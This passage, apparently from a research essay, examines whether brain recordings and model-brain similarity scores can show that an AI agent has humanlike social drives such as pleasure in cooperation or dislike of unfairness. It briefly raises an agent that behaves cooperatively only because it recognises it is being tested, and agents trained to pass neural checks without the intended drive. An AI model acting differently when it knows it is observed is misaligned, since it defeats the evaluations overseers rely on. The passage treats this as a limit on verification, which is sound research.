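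As before, lasting mutual cooperation is worth 30 to the selfish agent and 60 to the agent with the bonus. If the partner defects instead, either agent gets 0 now and 1 in each later round, which is worth 0.9 × 1/(1 − 0.9) = 9. Before it learns what the partner did, the selfish agent therefore expects 0.5 × 30 + 0.5 × 9 = 19.5. On learning that the partner cooperated, it has a prediction error of

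30 − 19.5 = +10.5

The agent with the bonus expects 0.5 × 60 + 0.5 × 9 = 34.5, so its prediction error is

60 − 34.5 = +25.5

Both errors are positive, and the second is more than twice as large. But brain signals have no fixed units, so the same response could measure 10.5 in one person's scan and 25.5 in another's.

The comparison with a machine's payoff solves this problem only if the two payoffs have the same consequences. Suppose a machine pays each agent either 3 or 0 with equal odds, and the result affects nothing later. Winning gives both agents a prediction error of 3 − 1.5 = +1.5. In the repeated game, the selfish agent therefore responds seven times as strongly to mutual cooperation as to an equal payoff from the machine, and the agent with the bonus responds 17 times as strongly. Rilling and colleagues found only that the social payoff produced a larger response in their first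 experiment. Because both agents would show this, the result doesn't indicate which one a person resembles.

### A single round with a matched payoff

A single round with a stranger removes the value of future cooperation. The selfish agent then gets 3 if the partner cooperates and 0 if not, so it expects 1.5 and has a prediction error of +1.5 at mutual cooperation. The agent with the bonus gets 6 or 0, so it expects 3 and has an error of +3.

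| Prediction error when the agent learns that it has won | Selfish agent | Agent with cooperation bonus |
|---|---|---|
| Mutual cooperation in the repeated game | +10.5 | +25.5 |
| Mutual cooperation in a single round | +1.5 | +3 |
| Equal payoff from a machine | +1.5 | +1.5 |

The selfish agent should respond equally to the partner and the machine, while the agent with the bonus should respond twice as strongly to the partner, so the scale no longer matters. The researcher could add machine payoffs of 6 to check whether the brain signal grows in proportion to reward. For a person with the bonus, winning 3 through cooperation should then produce the same signal as winning 6 from the machine.

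The machine's odds also have to match what the subject expects of the partner. If the subject thinks the partner has an 80 percent chance of cooperating, the agent with the bonus expects 0.8 × 6 = 4.8, and mutual cooperation gives an error of only +1.2. That is less than the +1.5 from a machine with even odds, even though the subject finds cooperation twice as rewarding. The researcher should therefore ask subjects how likely they think their partners are to cooperate and set the machine's odds accordingly.

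An obvious objection to using a scanner here is that the agent's choice already reveals its motive. In a single round with even odds, the selfish agent expects 1.5 from cooperating and 3 from defecting, so it defects. To observe its response to mutual cooperation, the researcher would have to make some of the agent's choices for it.

The scan becomes more useful if people cooperate in a single round for a reason that has nothing to do with the partner. Suppose someone cares only about money and looking good to the experimenter, and appearing cooperative is worth 2 to them whatever the partner does. Cooperating is worth 1.5 + 2 = 3.5 on average and defecting is worth 3, so this person cooperates. But the 2 is certain as soon as they choose, so it cancels out of the prediction error. If the partner also cooperates, the error is (3 + 2) − 3.5 = +1.5, the same as for the machine. This person's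 choices resemble those of someone who enjoys mutual cooperation, but a brain scan could in principle show the difference.

By the same calculation, the comparison could miss a real social drive. Someone who enjoys cooperating, regardless of what the partner does, would also have an error of +1.5 in both conditions. So would the agent with a guilt term and no envy term, because neither mutual cooperation nor being cheated puts it ahead of its partner. A stronger response to the partner than to the machine would therefore support only pleasure in mutual cooperation. Equal responses would count against that drive but not against social drives in general.

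### Altruistic and strategic giving across many studies

Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn (2019), in *A comparative fMRI meta-analysis of altruistic and strategic decisions to give*, combined 36 studies to look for differences in brain activity between the two kinds of giving. They classed giving as altruistic if it could bring the giver no external reward, as in dictator games and donations to charity, and as strategic if it might benefit the giver later, as in trust games and prisoner's dilemmas. The studies had 1,150 participants, 557 in the altruistic group and 593 in the strategic group.

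Strategic and altruistic giving activated overlapping reward regions when each was compared with selfish choices. Strategic giving produced more activity in the striatum, while altruistic giving produced more in the subgenual anterior cingulate cortex, a small region deep in the middle of the frontal lobes. A striatal response during a cooperative choice is therefore poor evidence for an intrinsic drive, and a particularly strong one may suggest that the person hopes to gain something. This doesn't directly contradict Rilling and colleagues' interpretation, because the meta-analysis covered the moment of decision, while their main result concerned when players learned the outcome.

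The cingulate result looks more promising as a sign of intrinsic motivation. But altruistic and strategic giving were studied in different games, so the two sets of studies differed in more than motive. A player in a dictator game knows at once what a gift will cost, while a player in a trust game has to guess what the partner will do and wait to find out. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn point out that the two kinds of decision differ in how certain and immediate the rewards are and in how people think about each other's minds. They also note that strategic giving can include the intrinsic rewards of altruistic giving. For example, a person in a trust game may enjoy being generous and also expect to profit.

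A researcher would isolate the motive by keeping the game the same and changing only whether the partner can return the favor. Two earlier studies came close by comparing dictator games with ultimatum games, where the proposer has to worry about rejection. The brain regions they reported did not overlap. The meta-analysis is more reliable than either study, but it describes averages over hundreds of people and provides little evidence about whether a scan could identify one person's motive.

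### Unfair offers and reverse inference

The insula's response to unfair offers is the usual reference signal for a dislike of unfair treatment. Sanfey (2003), in *The Neural Basis of Economic Decision-Making in the Ultimatum Game*, scanned 19 responders. They believed that they would play one round with each of ten people, and that none of the ten would learn how they responded to the others. They also received ten offers from a computer and played ten control rounds where they got money for pressing a button. Every offer divided 10 dollars. Half were equal, and the rest gave the responder 1, 2 or 3 dollars.

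The left and right anterior insula both responded more to unfair offers than to fair ones, and more to a $1 offer from a person than to a $2 offer. They also responded more to unfair offers from people than to the same offers from a computer or to low payments in the control rounds.

These comparisons answer part of the objection that a low offer disappoints even someone who cares only about money. To such a person, one dollar from a computer should be just as disappointing as one dollar from a person. But the subjects also rejected offers of 1 and 2 dollars significantly more often when they came from a person, so their choices alone suggest that they cared about more than money. Neither the brain data nor the choices show whether the dislike of unfairness is innate. Someone who had learned in daily life to protect their reputation might also react more strongly to people than to computers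 on both measures.

The right insula was also more active during unfair offers that the subject went on to reject, and subjects with a stronger response rejected more of them. The signal would therefore add to the choice data only if it could distinguish people who made the same choice. A good test would compare unfair offers that subjects accepted from a person with equal offers that they accepted from a computer. If the insula still responded more to the person, this would suggest that subjects disliked the unfairness but accepted for the money, which their choices alone would not show.

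Sanfey interprets the insula response as negative emotion, perhaps anger or disgust. Sanfey cites studies that found insula activity during these emotions, but also cites studies of pain, hunger, thirst and bodily arousal. The more states that involve the insula, the less we can infer from its activity about what someone feels. In 2006, the neuroscientist Russell Poldrack warned about inferring a mental state from activity in a brain region, which is called reverse inference.

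The strength of an inference from brain activity to a motive depends on how selectively the region responds to that motive. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the insula is active in 80 percent of situations that provoke moral disgust and 40 percent of those that don't. Seeing it active then doubles the odds of disgust. If it were active in only 5 percent of the other situations, the odds would rise sixteenfold.

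Poor selectivity also weakens the inference from striatal activity to an intrinsic pleasure in cooperation. Researchers first have to infer reward from the activity, and then infer what was rewarding. Hein and her colleagues avoided reverse inference by inducing the motives and measuring how often they could identify the induced motive from the brain data. A researcher validating a specification could similarly vary one social feature at a time, such as whether a low offer came from a person or a lottery, and test which specification predicts the observed change.

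### Promises that people later broke

A developer might hope to detect a bad motive before the agent acts on it. In *The Neural Circuitry of a Broken Promise*, Baumgartner, Fischbacher and colleagues (2009) looked for a way to do this in humans. Their subjects were 34 healthy male students, according to NEJM Clinician. Each played 24 rounds of a trust game, with a different partner each time. The partner could keep 2 units of money or send them to the subject. If the partner sent them, the experimenters multiplied them by five, and the subject could return half of the 10 units or keep everything.

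In half of the rounds, subjects first promised to share always, mostly, sometimes or never. Most promised to share always. One large group kept this promise and another broke it, so the promise was a poor guide to what a subject would do. Since a subject would never meet the same partner again, keeping the promise could only reduce his earnings. The researchers chose this design to study people who keep promises because it is right, not because it helps them later.

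The brain activity of the two groups differed before either had kept or broken a promise. While making promises and waiting for the partner's decision, the promise breakers showed a distinctive pattern in the anterior insula, the anterior cingulate and part of the frontal lobe. Baumgartner and colleagues had expected such signals to reflect emotional conflict and stressful uncertainty. Reading the signals this way is again a reverse inference, and calling them a "perfidious brain activity pattern", as they do in their summary, goes well beyond it. The signals could still help predict broken promises even if nobody knew what the subjects were feeling.

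But the subjects' behavior in the rounds without promises, which is much cheaper to measure, also identified the promise breakers. They almost never shared in those rounds, while the promise keepers almost always did. Across subjects, the share of money returned with a promise correlated at 0.89 with the share returned without one, so a subject's behavior when he had promised nothing predicted fairly well whether he would keep his word.

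A developer could do the same by testing an agent in games with and without promises. This would fail if the agent shared because it recognized that it was being tested. The human experiment can't show whether brain-like signals would help in that case, because its dishonest subjects made no effort to hide their behavior in the other rounds.

### How reliable the measurements are

All of these experiments were small, and some of their most interesting results concern differences between individuals. For example, Rilling and colleagues found that women with a stronger striatal response were more likely to continue cooperating (r = 0.70). With 17 subjects, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0.33 to 0.88, so the true relationship could be anywhere from fairly weak to very strong.

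Such correlations also require a measurement that gives similar results when the same person returns to the scanner. In 2020, Maxwell Elliott and colleagues reported that common fMRI measures of activity during a task often have poor test-retest reliability. Noise of this kind weakens any correlation with behavior. In the standard formula,

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of brain measure × reliability of behavioral measure)

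Suppose the brain measure has a reliability of 0.4 and the behavioral measure 0.9. Measurement error then multiplies the true correlation by the square root of 0.4 × 0.9, which is 0.6, so a true correlation of 0.5 appears as 0.3. A researcher needs about 29 people to detect a correlation of 0.5 with the usual 80 percent chance of success, and about 85 to detect one of 0.3.

Poor reliability matters less for group averages. A game can activate the insula in nearly everyone and still be a poor way to rank people by the strength of their response. A researcher who wants to know whether people in general respond more to unfair humans than to unfair computers can average out the noise. But matching selfish agents with selfish people and cooperative agents with cooperative people requires measuring individuals, and poor reliability is a serious obstacle to that.

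The analysis introduces further uncertainty. Also in 2020, Rotem Botvinik-Nezer and colleagues reported that dozens of teams testing the same hypotheses on the same set of scans processed the data differently and often reached different conclusions. Dynamic causal models also require the researcher to decide which connections may exist. Hein and her colleagues left out connections from the striatum to the other two regions because most of its output reaches the cortex indirectly. That was reasonable, but another team might have chosen differently and found different strengths for the remaining connections.

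Some of these problems have become easier to manage. Philip Kragel and colleagues replied to Elliott's team in 2021 that fMRI can be much more reliable when researchers use patterns of activity across many locations instead of the average in one region. Cutler and Campbell-Meiklejohn asked other researchers for complete statistical brain maps, which preserve weak effects that a list of peak locations leaves out. They also corrected for studies in which the scanner had lost the signal near the sinuses, where an important reward region lies. But they obtained usable maps for only 18 of the 35 altruistic studies and 10 of the 45 strategic studies they identified, so their sample depended heavily on who was willing to share.

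Researchers can also choose the comparison and the method of analysis before they see the data, and then test the result on new people. For the single-round experiment, they would first decide which part of the striatum to measure and how much stronger its response to the partner must be than its response to the machine. They would also need to show that subjects believed the partner was human. For this reason, Rilling and colleagues introduced their subjects to real people before the scan, even when a computer program made all the partner's choices.

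## Do similarity scores detect a difference in drive?

Even if recordings from people contain a trace of their motives, a developer still has to compare an agent with those recordings, and usually summarizes the comparison in a single similarity score. An agent that lacks the motive can still score high, and how easily this happens depends on how the developer calculates the score.

### How researchers score a match

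One method predicts the brain's activity from the agent's. The researcher puts the agent and a person in the same situations and enters the agent's activity in a table X, with a row for each situation and a column for each unit. For each recording site in the brain, with activity y, the researcher then finds the weights w that minimize

‖y − Xw‖² + λ‖w‖²

The first term measures how far the predictions are from the recordings. The second penalizes extreme weights, and λ sets the strength of that penalty. The score is the correlation between predicted and recorded activity in situations the researcher did not use to fit the weights.

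Because the weights are free, regression can enlarge a signal that is tiny in the agent. It also doesn't lower an agent's score for having units that correspond to nothing in the brain, and it doesn't measure what the agent does with a signal. *Model-brain comparison using inter-animal transforms* (2025) explains that matching a model to several individuals one unit at a time is likely to fail because individuals vary. Regression gets around this problem, but the paper adds that the free weights also make it worse at telling the right mechanism from others. Some researchers have therefore proposed stricter ways of matching.

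When a study has many recording sites, researchers often report the median score, which Feather and colleagues recommend because outliers have little effect on it. But in a study of a social drive, the outliers may be what the researcher is looking for. If 98 of 100 sites respond to the payoffs and 2 respond to the pleasure of cooperating, an agent that predicts the 98 perfectly and the 2 not at all has a median score of 1.

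Another method compares how the two systems arrange the situations relative to each other, without predicting any particular site. Representational similarity analysis, described earlier, does this with the differences between situations. A close relative, centered kernel alignment (CKA), uses their similarities. If Y is the table of brain recordings, and every column of X and Y has a mean of zero, then

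CKA = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ × ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The result is 1 if the two arrangements are the same apart from rotation and overall size. CKA therefore ignores which units carry which information. It also gives the most weight to whatever makes the activity vary most.

In model-based imaging, the researcher takes a single variable from the agent, such as its prediction error on each trial, adjusts it for the delay in blood flow, and fits

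recorded activity = a + b × prediction error + noise

at each location in the brain. If b is reliably above zero, the researcher concludes that activity there tracks prediction errors. This ignores everything else in the agent. It also ignores the size of the agent's rewards, because b can take any value.

For example, if the selfish agent and the agent with the cooperation bonus both cooperate in the single rounds described earlier, the second agent's prediction errors are exactly twice the first's, so both series fit the recordings equally well. Adding an equal number of payoffs from a machine, for which the two agents have the same errors, lowers the correlation between the series only to 0.95, since both still rise with every win and fall with every loss. A researcher who tests each series separately will probably find that both fit the recordings.

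Robert Wilson and Yael Niv reported in 2015 that the results of model-based imaging can stay nearly the same even when the model's learning rate, which sets how quickly expectations change, is badly wrong. A short calculation shows why. If rewards vary at random from trial to trial, the prediction errors of a learner with a rate of 0.1 correlate at 0.97 with those of a learner with a rate of 0.3, because most of the variation comes from the rewards. Researchers can therefore find where the brain tracks prediction errors without having exactly the right model, but it is harder for them to choose between two models.

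### A drive in 2 percent of the activity

Scores that compare whole patterns of activity have a similar weakness, which a simple example makes exact. Let two agents share a signal S, which reflects the payoffs, the screen, the button press and so on. Each also has its own reward signal, R₁ or R₂, and the two are independent of each other and of S. S makes up 98 percent of each agent's variance and the reward signal makes up 2 percent. Then

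first agent = S + R₁

second agent = S + R₂

Only S contributes to the two agents' covariance, which is 0.98. Each agent's total variance is 1, so their correlation is also 0.98. If people's brains work exactly like the first agent, the second agent scores 0.98 even though it shares none of the human reward signal.

Real rivals could be even harder to separate, because their reward signals may not be independent. If the signals correlate at 0.95, as the prediction errors did above, the overall correlation is 0.98 + 0.02 × 0.95, or about 0.999.

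A researcher might expect a more sophisticated score to do better. Cloos, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Differentiable Optimization of Similarity Scores Between Models and Brains*, derived how several scores respond when one component of the activity turns into noise of the same size. CKA depends on the square of each component's variance. If the shared signal is a single component, the second agent's score is therefore about

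0.98² / (0.98² + 0.02²) = 0.9996

Squaring the variances makes a small component contribute almost nothing to the score. Normalized Bures similarity uses the variances without squaring them and gives 0.98. Angular Procrustes rotates one set of activity to fit the other as closely as possible and then measures the angle that remains. It is the most sensitive of these measures to small components.

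| Measure | First agent | Second agent |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 1 | 0.9996 |
| Normalized Bures similarity | 1 | 0.98 |
| Angular Procrustes | 1 | 0.87 |
| Correlation of the reward signal alone | 1 | 0 |

In practice the first agent wouldn't score 1 either. If half of the variance in the recordings is noise, the plain correlations fall from 1 and 0.98 to 0.71 and 0.69. An agent with the right reward signal would also score lower than the second agent if a tenth of its activity differed from the brain's for some unrelated reason, because its correlation would be 0.90 even before noise.

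The last row of the table describes a test aimed at the drive, such as the earlier comparison of matched payoffs from a partner and a machine. Subtracting one response from the other cancels the shared activity, and the remainder depends on the reward signal.

The signal is still small. If each recording contains noise with as much variance as all the activity put together, the researcher needs about 200 trials of each kind to have the usual 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Trials from several people can count toward this total if the question is about people in general. A more serious limitation is that the researcher has to know which variable to test. A whole-pattern score could in principle reveal a difference nobody had thought of, but only if the difference is large.

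### Scores on systems with a known answer

Nobody knows in advance how the brain works, so it is hard to tell whether a high similarity score is misleading. Cloos and colleagues avoided this problem by using artificial data. They started with random noise and repeatedly adjusted it to raise its similarity score with recordings from monkeys. As the score rose, they checked whether the data had also come to contain the information the monkeys needed for their task.

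In one task, a monkey saw colored moving dots and judged either their color or their motion, depending on a cue. The artificial data could score near 1 on CKA, and on regression without a penalty for extreme weights, even when the cue could be decoded less accurately from the data than from the monkeys' neurons. Even regression with a penalty, tested on situations left out of the fitting, did not guarantee that the data encoded the task as the neurons did.

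Cloos and colleagues also found no single score that counts as good across measures and datasets. In one set of recordings, the score at which the artificial data contained most of the task information ranged from less than 0.5 to almost 1, depending on the measure. With angular Procrustes, a score above 0.5 might be good in that dataset, but another dataset required more than 0.8. The second agent's 0.87 in the table above therefore means little without a reference point from the same data.

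These experiments show that a high score is possible without the variable that matters, but they don't show how often this happens. Noise adjusted to fit a recording is a worst case, because an agent that has learned a task must represent whatever the task requires, including the cue. But a selfish agent can learn to cooperate in a repeated game without any bonus, so learning the task does not require it to acquire the human reward signal.

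Han, Poggio and Cheung (2023), in *System Identification of Neural Systems*, tested ordinary trained networks instead. Very different networks had received nearly the same scores when researchers compared them with the visual cortex of monkeys. In three of the four regions examined, the standard deviation of the scores was below 0.03. Storrs, Kietzmann and colleagues (2021), in *Diverse Deep Neural Networks All Predict Human IT Well*, got similar results when they compared nine network designs with a high-level visual region in people, after training the networks and fitting them to the brain data. Either the networks were about equally good models of the brain, or some were better and the scores didn't show it.

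To find out, Han and colleagues replaced the brain with a network whose design they knew. They recorded the activity of 3,000 units from each layer of this target network and scored six candidate networks against it. One candidate had the same design as the target, usually with different random starting weights. The test used thousands of images and had no noise, so conditions were much better than in any laboratory.

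Regression scored the right design highest for most layers, but it scored a wrong one highest for several layers of three of the networks. When the target was ResNet18, which passes information in one direction, the highest score sometimes went to CORnet-S, which has feedback connections. A neuroscientist relying on this score would have wrongly concluded that the target had feedback. CKA always ranked the right design first, but sometimes only narrowly. Its margin grew when the researchers used all the target's units.

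Han and colleagues then tested whether the scores could show if a target uses convolution, which applies the same small filter across an image, or attention, which lets distant parts of the image influence each other directly. Theorists often ask this broader question about the brain. The team compared 12 convolutional networks and 14 attention networks with three targets, and the two groups' scores overlapped in almost every layer. Details such as the number of layers could matter more than the type of computation.

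Scores may still be able to detect a drive. All these networks had learned the same task, so the experiment tested whether scores can reveal how a network works, and much of that may not matter to a developer. A developer could easily adapt the method by using an agent trained with the cooperation bonus as a stand-in for the brain, adding scanner-like noise, and checking whether the score ranks other agents with the bonus above selfish ones. If the score fails this test, where the right answer is known, there is little reason to trust it when comparing agents with people.

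Han and colleagues summarize such a test with an identifiability index,

(score of the right candidate − average score of the wrong ones) / (their sum)

The index is 0.02/1.98, or about 0.01, for the correlations in the 98 percent example, and 1 for the reward signal alone. It also depended on the images used. Networks were easier to identify with pictures of objects and natural scenes than with pictures of textures and noise, and Han and colleagues suggest designing images specifically to separate rival designs. The equivalent for social drives would be to choose games in which the candidate specifications predict different signals.

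### Inferring a goal from a high score

A developer who finds that an agent resembles the brain would like to conclude that people have the reward the agent was trained on. Neuroscientists have drawn this kind of conclusion about grid cells, which are neurons in the medial entorhinal cortex of mammals. Each grid cell fires whenever the animal reaches a point on a regular triangular lattice that covers the space around it. The cells form modules, and the lattice spacing grows by a factor of roughly 1.4 from one module to the next. Several groups reported that artificial networks develop similar units when they learn path integration, which means tracking one's position from one's own movements. This suggested that the function of grid cells is path integration.

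Schaeffer, Khona and Fiete (2022), in *No Free Lunch from Deep Learning in Neuroscience*, trained more than 11,000 networks to check this. Most learned to track their position to within 10 centimeters, but few developed anything like grid cells, even though a single sufficiently grid-like unit was enough for a network to qualify and the researchers had concentrated on settings known to work. Grid-like units appeared only when the network had to output its position in a particular format that programmers had chosen. Even then, nearly all networks had one grid spacing instead of several. When the researchers made the format more like that of real neurons, the networks tracked position just as well but no longer developed grid-like units.

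Yet an earlier study had found that networks of this kind could explain nearly as much of the variation in a mouse's entorhinal activity as other mice could. By that standard they were almost perfect models of the region, although they lacked one of the best-known features of its grid cells.

Schaeffer and colleagues suspect that regression favors networks whose activity varies along many independent dimensions, because these give the regression more to fit with. Networks with more dimensions did have higher published scores, but the researchers warn that this is not yet strong evidence. Feather and colleagues dispute the explanation, citing a simple network with a high score and few dimensions, and studies of human vision and hearing in which the number of dimensions didn't account for the scores.

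Another possible explanation is that the entorhinal cortex contains many cells that are not grid cells. Feather and colleagues mention that models with only grid cells predicted the region's activity poorly, so a network could score well by matching the other cells. That would be a success for someone modeling the whole region, but it wouldn't explain why grid cells exist. A developer looking for a drive has the same problem, because a high score could come from matching activity unrelated to the drive.

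The case also shows two obstacles to inferring a goal from a match, which Schaeffer and colleagues state in general terms. Different goals can lead to the same internal activity, so we can't tell from a match which goal produced it. An agent trained on the right reward may also fail to match, because one goal can lead to many kinds of activity. Knowing more about the constraints on real brains would reduce both problems.

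Research on grid cells has still made progress. *If Grid Cells are the Answer, What is the Question?* (2026), a review of theories about what the cells are for, concludes that they are the most efficient way to represent space for an animal that has to do path integration. If efficiency were the only requirement, a different code would be better. Much of the evidence came from specific facts about single neurons, which the review calls "incredibly constraining" even though a rat has only tens of thousands of grid cells. The review describes trained networks as less helpful, since in complex tasks they are often as confusing as the brain. This suggests that neural data could help identify a drive, but that precise predictions about a few signals would be more useful than a high average score.

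### The same activity with different rewards

Similarity scores compare activity, but a drive may depend on how the agent uses that activity. Suppose two agents each have one unit that represents the money they are offered, m, and one that represents the shortfall from an equal split, u. The first agent values an offer at m − 1.5u and the second at m. Their units respond identically to every offer, so any similarity score based on these units is perfect. But when someone offers 2 dollars out of 10, the first agent refuses, as in the earlier example, and the second accepts. A researcher would have to measure the value each agent assigns to the offer, or how strongly u affects that value, to see the difference.

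Similarity scores can also be low when two agents have the same drive. If the first agent's unfairness unit were ten times as active and the weight on it were reduced from 1.5 to 0.15, the agent would make exactly the same choices. But if m and u vary independently and by equal amounts, CKA between the two versions is only 0.71, much lower than the 0.9996 for the agent with the wrong drive in the earlier example.

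*Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) shows that neural networks in general can have similar internal activity but do different things, or do the same thing with different internal activity. The evidence comes from a mathematical analysis of networks with two layers of linear units and from simulations of nonlinear networks.

They also found an exception. Networks that keep working when random noise disturbs their weights have much less freedom in how they represent a task. A possible reason can be seen in the rescaled agent, where a small error in the weight on unfairness now has ten times the effect on choices because the weight multiplies a unit that is ten times as active. An agent that had to tolerate such errors would avoid this arrangement.

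If the brain has to tolerate similar errors, its representations may be less arbitrary than those of an ordinary network. Training agents with noise in their weights could then remove some incidental differences before the comparison. It wouldn't help with the two agents that share their activity but differ in what they value, because they are supposed to do different things. Braun and colleagues conclude that similar representations may reflect computational advantages, such as robustness, and not only what the networks do. A higher score could therefore show a developer that an agent copes with noise the way a brain does, without showing whether it has the same drives.

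### What follows from a correlation

Guest and Martin (2023) argue in *On Logical Inference over Brains, Behaviour, and Artificial Neural Networks* that the usual interpretation of a high score is a logical error. They accept that if a model works as the brain does, its activity will correlate with the brain's. Researchers reverse this statement when they observe the correlation and conclude that the model works as the brain does, a mistake known as affirming the consequent. Guest and Martin compare the situation to a clockwork clock and a digital one with identical faces. Both tell the time, but opening one reveals nothing about the mechanism of the other.

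Guest and Martin argue that researchers can't simply adopt the reversed statement as a premise, because researchers don't really believe it. Some networks classify photographs much as people do, but call a panda a gibbon after someone changes the picture's pixels in ways that people can't see. If a correlation guaranteed that a model does what people do, this failure would prove that the correlation had never existed. Researchers instead say that the network needs improvement.

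In *Modern Alchemy*, Guest, Scharfenberg and van Rooij say the error comes from confusing two kinds of reverse engineering. European alchemists who wanted to reproduce Chinese porcelain needed a material with the same relevant properties, such as whiteness and translucence. More than one recipe worked, and finding any of them was enough. Reverse engineering a computer is different, because an engineer can't work out what it computes from a list of shared properties. In their view, scientists who say that the mind is a computer but judge models by correlation are treating the mind like porcelain, as if matching its properties were enough to explain it.

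The objection is correct about proof, but scientists rarely prove anything in this sense, and a correlation can still be evidence. The statement that Guest and Martin accept is about how probable a neural match is if the right hypothesis is true. By Bayes's rule, the strength of the evidence also depends on how probable the match is under the rival hypothesis. Guest and Martin don't deny that data can support a theory, but they add that reasoning with probabilities requires the same care about the direction of the relationship. In the 98 percent example, an agent with the wrong drive is almost certain to match, so a match is at best weak evidence that an agent has the right one.

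Defenders of neural comparisons reply that they use the comparisons only to eliminate models. Elimination avoids the fallacy because, if a model that works as the brain does must correlate with it, a model that doesn't correlate can't work as the brain does. Feather and colleagues add that the candidate models can also perform difficult tasks, so they are not arbitrary curves fitted to data.

However, we can rely on the premise only if "works as the brain does" covers everything that affects the score. In the earlier ultimatum example, the agent that disliked unfairness scored about zero despite having the right drive. Its score would have justified rejecting it as a model of the recorded tissue, but not rejecting its drive. A low whole-pattern score is therefore a weak reason to eliminate a candidate specification. The absence of a signal that the specification requires would be a much stronger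 reason.

### Are researchers over-optimizing the scores?

According to Goodhart's law, a measure stops being a good measure once people make it their target. In the opinion piece *Does Maximizing Neural Regression Scores Teach Us About the Brain?*, Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2024) argue that this has happened in neuroscience. They argue that the field never settled what makes a model good and used its ability to predict neural activity as a substitute. In their view, researchers who chose the models with the best scores learned about the general properties of regression instead of the brain.

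Feather and colleagues answer that scores would have risen steadily if researchers had learned to game them, but the scores have leveled off or fallen in several areas. The largest gains came from advances in artificial intelligence, such as deeper networks and better training methods, and simple tricks have not produced a perfect match. Training on more data has made networks behave more like people, but it doesn't seem to be enough to make their activity more like the brain's.

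This is good evidence that the scores are hard to push to their maximum, but weaker evidence that they measure the right thing. Scores could level off because the remaining differences are hard to remove, while the ranking of the models still depends on irrelevant features. Developers may also optimize a score much harder than a research field does. They can train thousands of agents automatically and keep the best, or include the score in training, and Cloos and colleagues' adjusted noise shows how much direct optimization can raise a score.

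Feather and colleagues also recommend using several measures, and point out that studies commonly do. They report that regression and measures with no fitted weights generally agree on which kinds of networks are better, across several species and brain regions. Cloos and colleagues found less agreement. When they compared trained networks with two sets of monkey recordings, the measures ranked the networks differently and even gave conflicting results on whether the networks were good models at all.

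The two findings may be compatible, since measures can agree on broad trends and disagree about particular networks. Either way, agreement between measures is weaker evidence if they miss the same differences. Cloos and colleagues found that, in one dataset, a high angular Procrustes score guarantees a high CKA score, so CKA adds little once an agent has done well on the stricter measure. A developer who already has a whole-pattern score would gain more from adding a test of the reward signal than from adding another whole-pattern score.

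The researcher also has to decide what the recordings are supposed to show, as a dispute about vision illustrates. Gaurav Malhotra and Jeffrey Bowers claimed in 2024 that networks predict activity in a high-level visual region largely because of how they process the background of an image. Feather and colleagues object that the region itself represents more than the category of the object, so a good model of it should too. This is a fair defense of the score as a measure of the region, but it doesn't help a researcher who wants to know whether the network recognizes objects as people do. Similarly, matching everything in the striatum wouldn't show that an agent enjoys cooperation.

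### Selecting agents and checking them

A developer can use neural data to choose among agents or to check an agent chosen by other means. These uses are easy to confuse, but a result is much weaker evidence as a check if the developer already used it to select the agent.

For example, suppose a neural test passes 90 percent of agents with the right drive and 20 percent of agents with the wrong one. A developer has 50 agents that behave alike, and 10 of them have the right drive. On average, 9 of these 10 pass, along with 8 of the other 40. Choosing an agent that passed therefore raises the chance of getting the right drive from 20 to 53 percent. That is a worthwhile improvement, but the developer can't cite the pass as further confirmation, because only agents that passed could have been chosen.

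The loss is greater if the question is whether a candidate specification is right about people. If the developer trains one agent on the specification and the agent passes, the odds that the specification is right rise by a factor of 0.9/0.2, or 4.5. If the developer instead trains 20 agents and reports only that at least one passed, the odds rise by a factor of only 1.01. Even with a wrong specification, the chance of at least one pass is 1 − 0.8²⁰, or about 99 percent, if the agents' results are independent. Reporting how many of the 20 passed would preserve much more of the evidence.

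If training rewards a high neural score, even the 20 percent figure no longer applies, because agents with the wrong drive will learn to pass too. A developer who wants an independent check therefore has to set some data aside before training begins. The data should come from different people and situations, and the check should look for something the selection score could have missed. For example, if an agent was chosen for its overall resemblance to the brain, the final check might compare its responses to partners with its responses to machines.

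The developer could also design new situations in which the agent's specification and its rivals predict very different signals. *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control* (Wang, Prince and colleagues, 2026) describes why this is a harder test than predicting ordinary data. Networks that accurately predict how visual neurons respond to natural images vary widely in how well they can generate images that control those neurons. Similarly, an agent could match people's average response to familiar games but be wrong about which changes to a game would strengthen or weaken that response.

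If an agent fails the final check and the developer adjusts and retests it on the same recordings, the check becomes another round of selection and loses its value. Each new version therefore needs new recordings, and because these come from people in scanners, a developer can probably make only a few attempts.

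## Does a closer internal match predict behavior in new situations?

A developer who can run only a few neural-level checks needs to know whether passing them helps predict what an agent will do next. The hope is that, among agents that have behaved alike on every test so far, those with internal signals closer to people's should also make more humanlike choices in untested situations. That would justify the work of matching agents to people at the neural level. Otherwise, a close match may still interest neuroscientists, but developers have little reason to test for it.

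A closer internal match can help predict behavior in new situations only if agents that do equally well on the same tests sometimes behave differently in those situations. There is good evidence that neural networks do.

### Equal scores and unequal generalization

In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained 100 copies of the language model BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of the examples and in the random starting weights of a small final layer. On new sentences of the same kind as those in training, all 100 scored between 83.6 and 84.8 percent.

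The researchers then tested the copies on sentence pairs designed to expose a shortcut, labeling one sentence as following from another whenever all its words appear there. For example, "The doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this one, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0 to 66 percent, compared with 50 percent for guessing.

The copies had agreed on far more than an average score. In the standard test, any two of them gave the same answer to about 93 percent of the questions, and all 100 got the same 526 questions wrong. Shared mistakes can look like a sign that two systems work the same way, but here they were compatible with very different responses to a simple change of word order. (Some of the 526 questions probably had the wrong answer in the dataset, so agreement on those means little.)

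In *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many different models that do about equally well on held-out data from the same source as the training data. They trained 50 copies of an image classifier that differed only in their random seed, the number that fixes the random choices in training. On ordinary photographs, the copies averaged 75.9 percent accuracy, with a standard deviation of about 0.1 percentage points. On heavily pixelated versions, the average fell to 19.7 percent and the standard deviation rose to 2.4 points. A copy's score on ordinary photographs was a poor predictor of its score on the pixelated ones.

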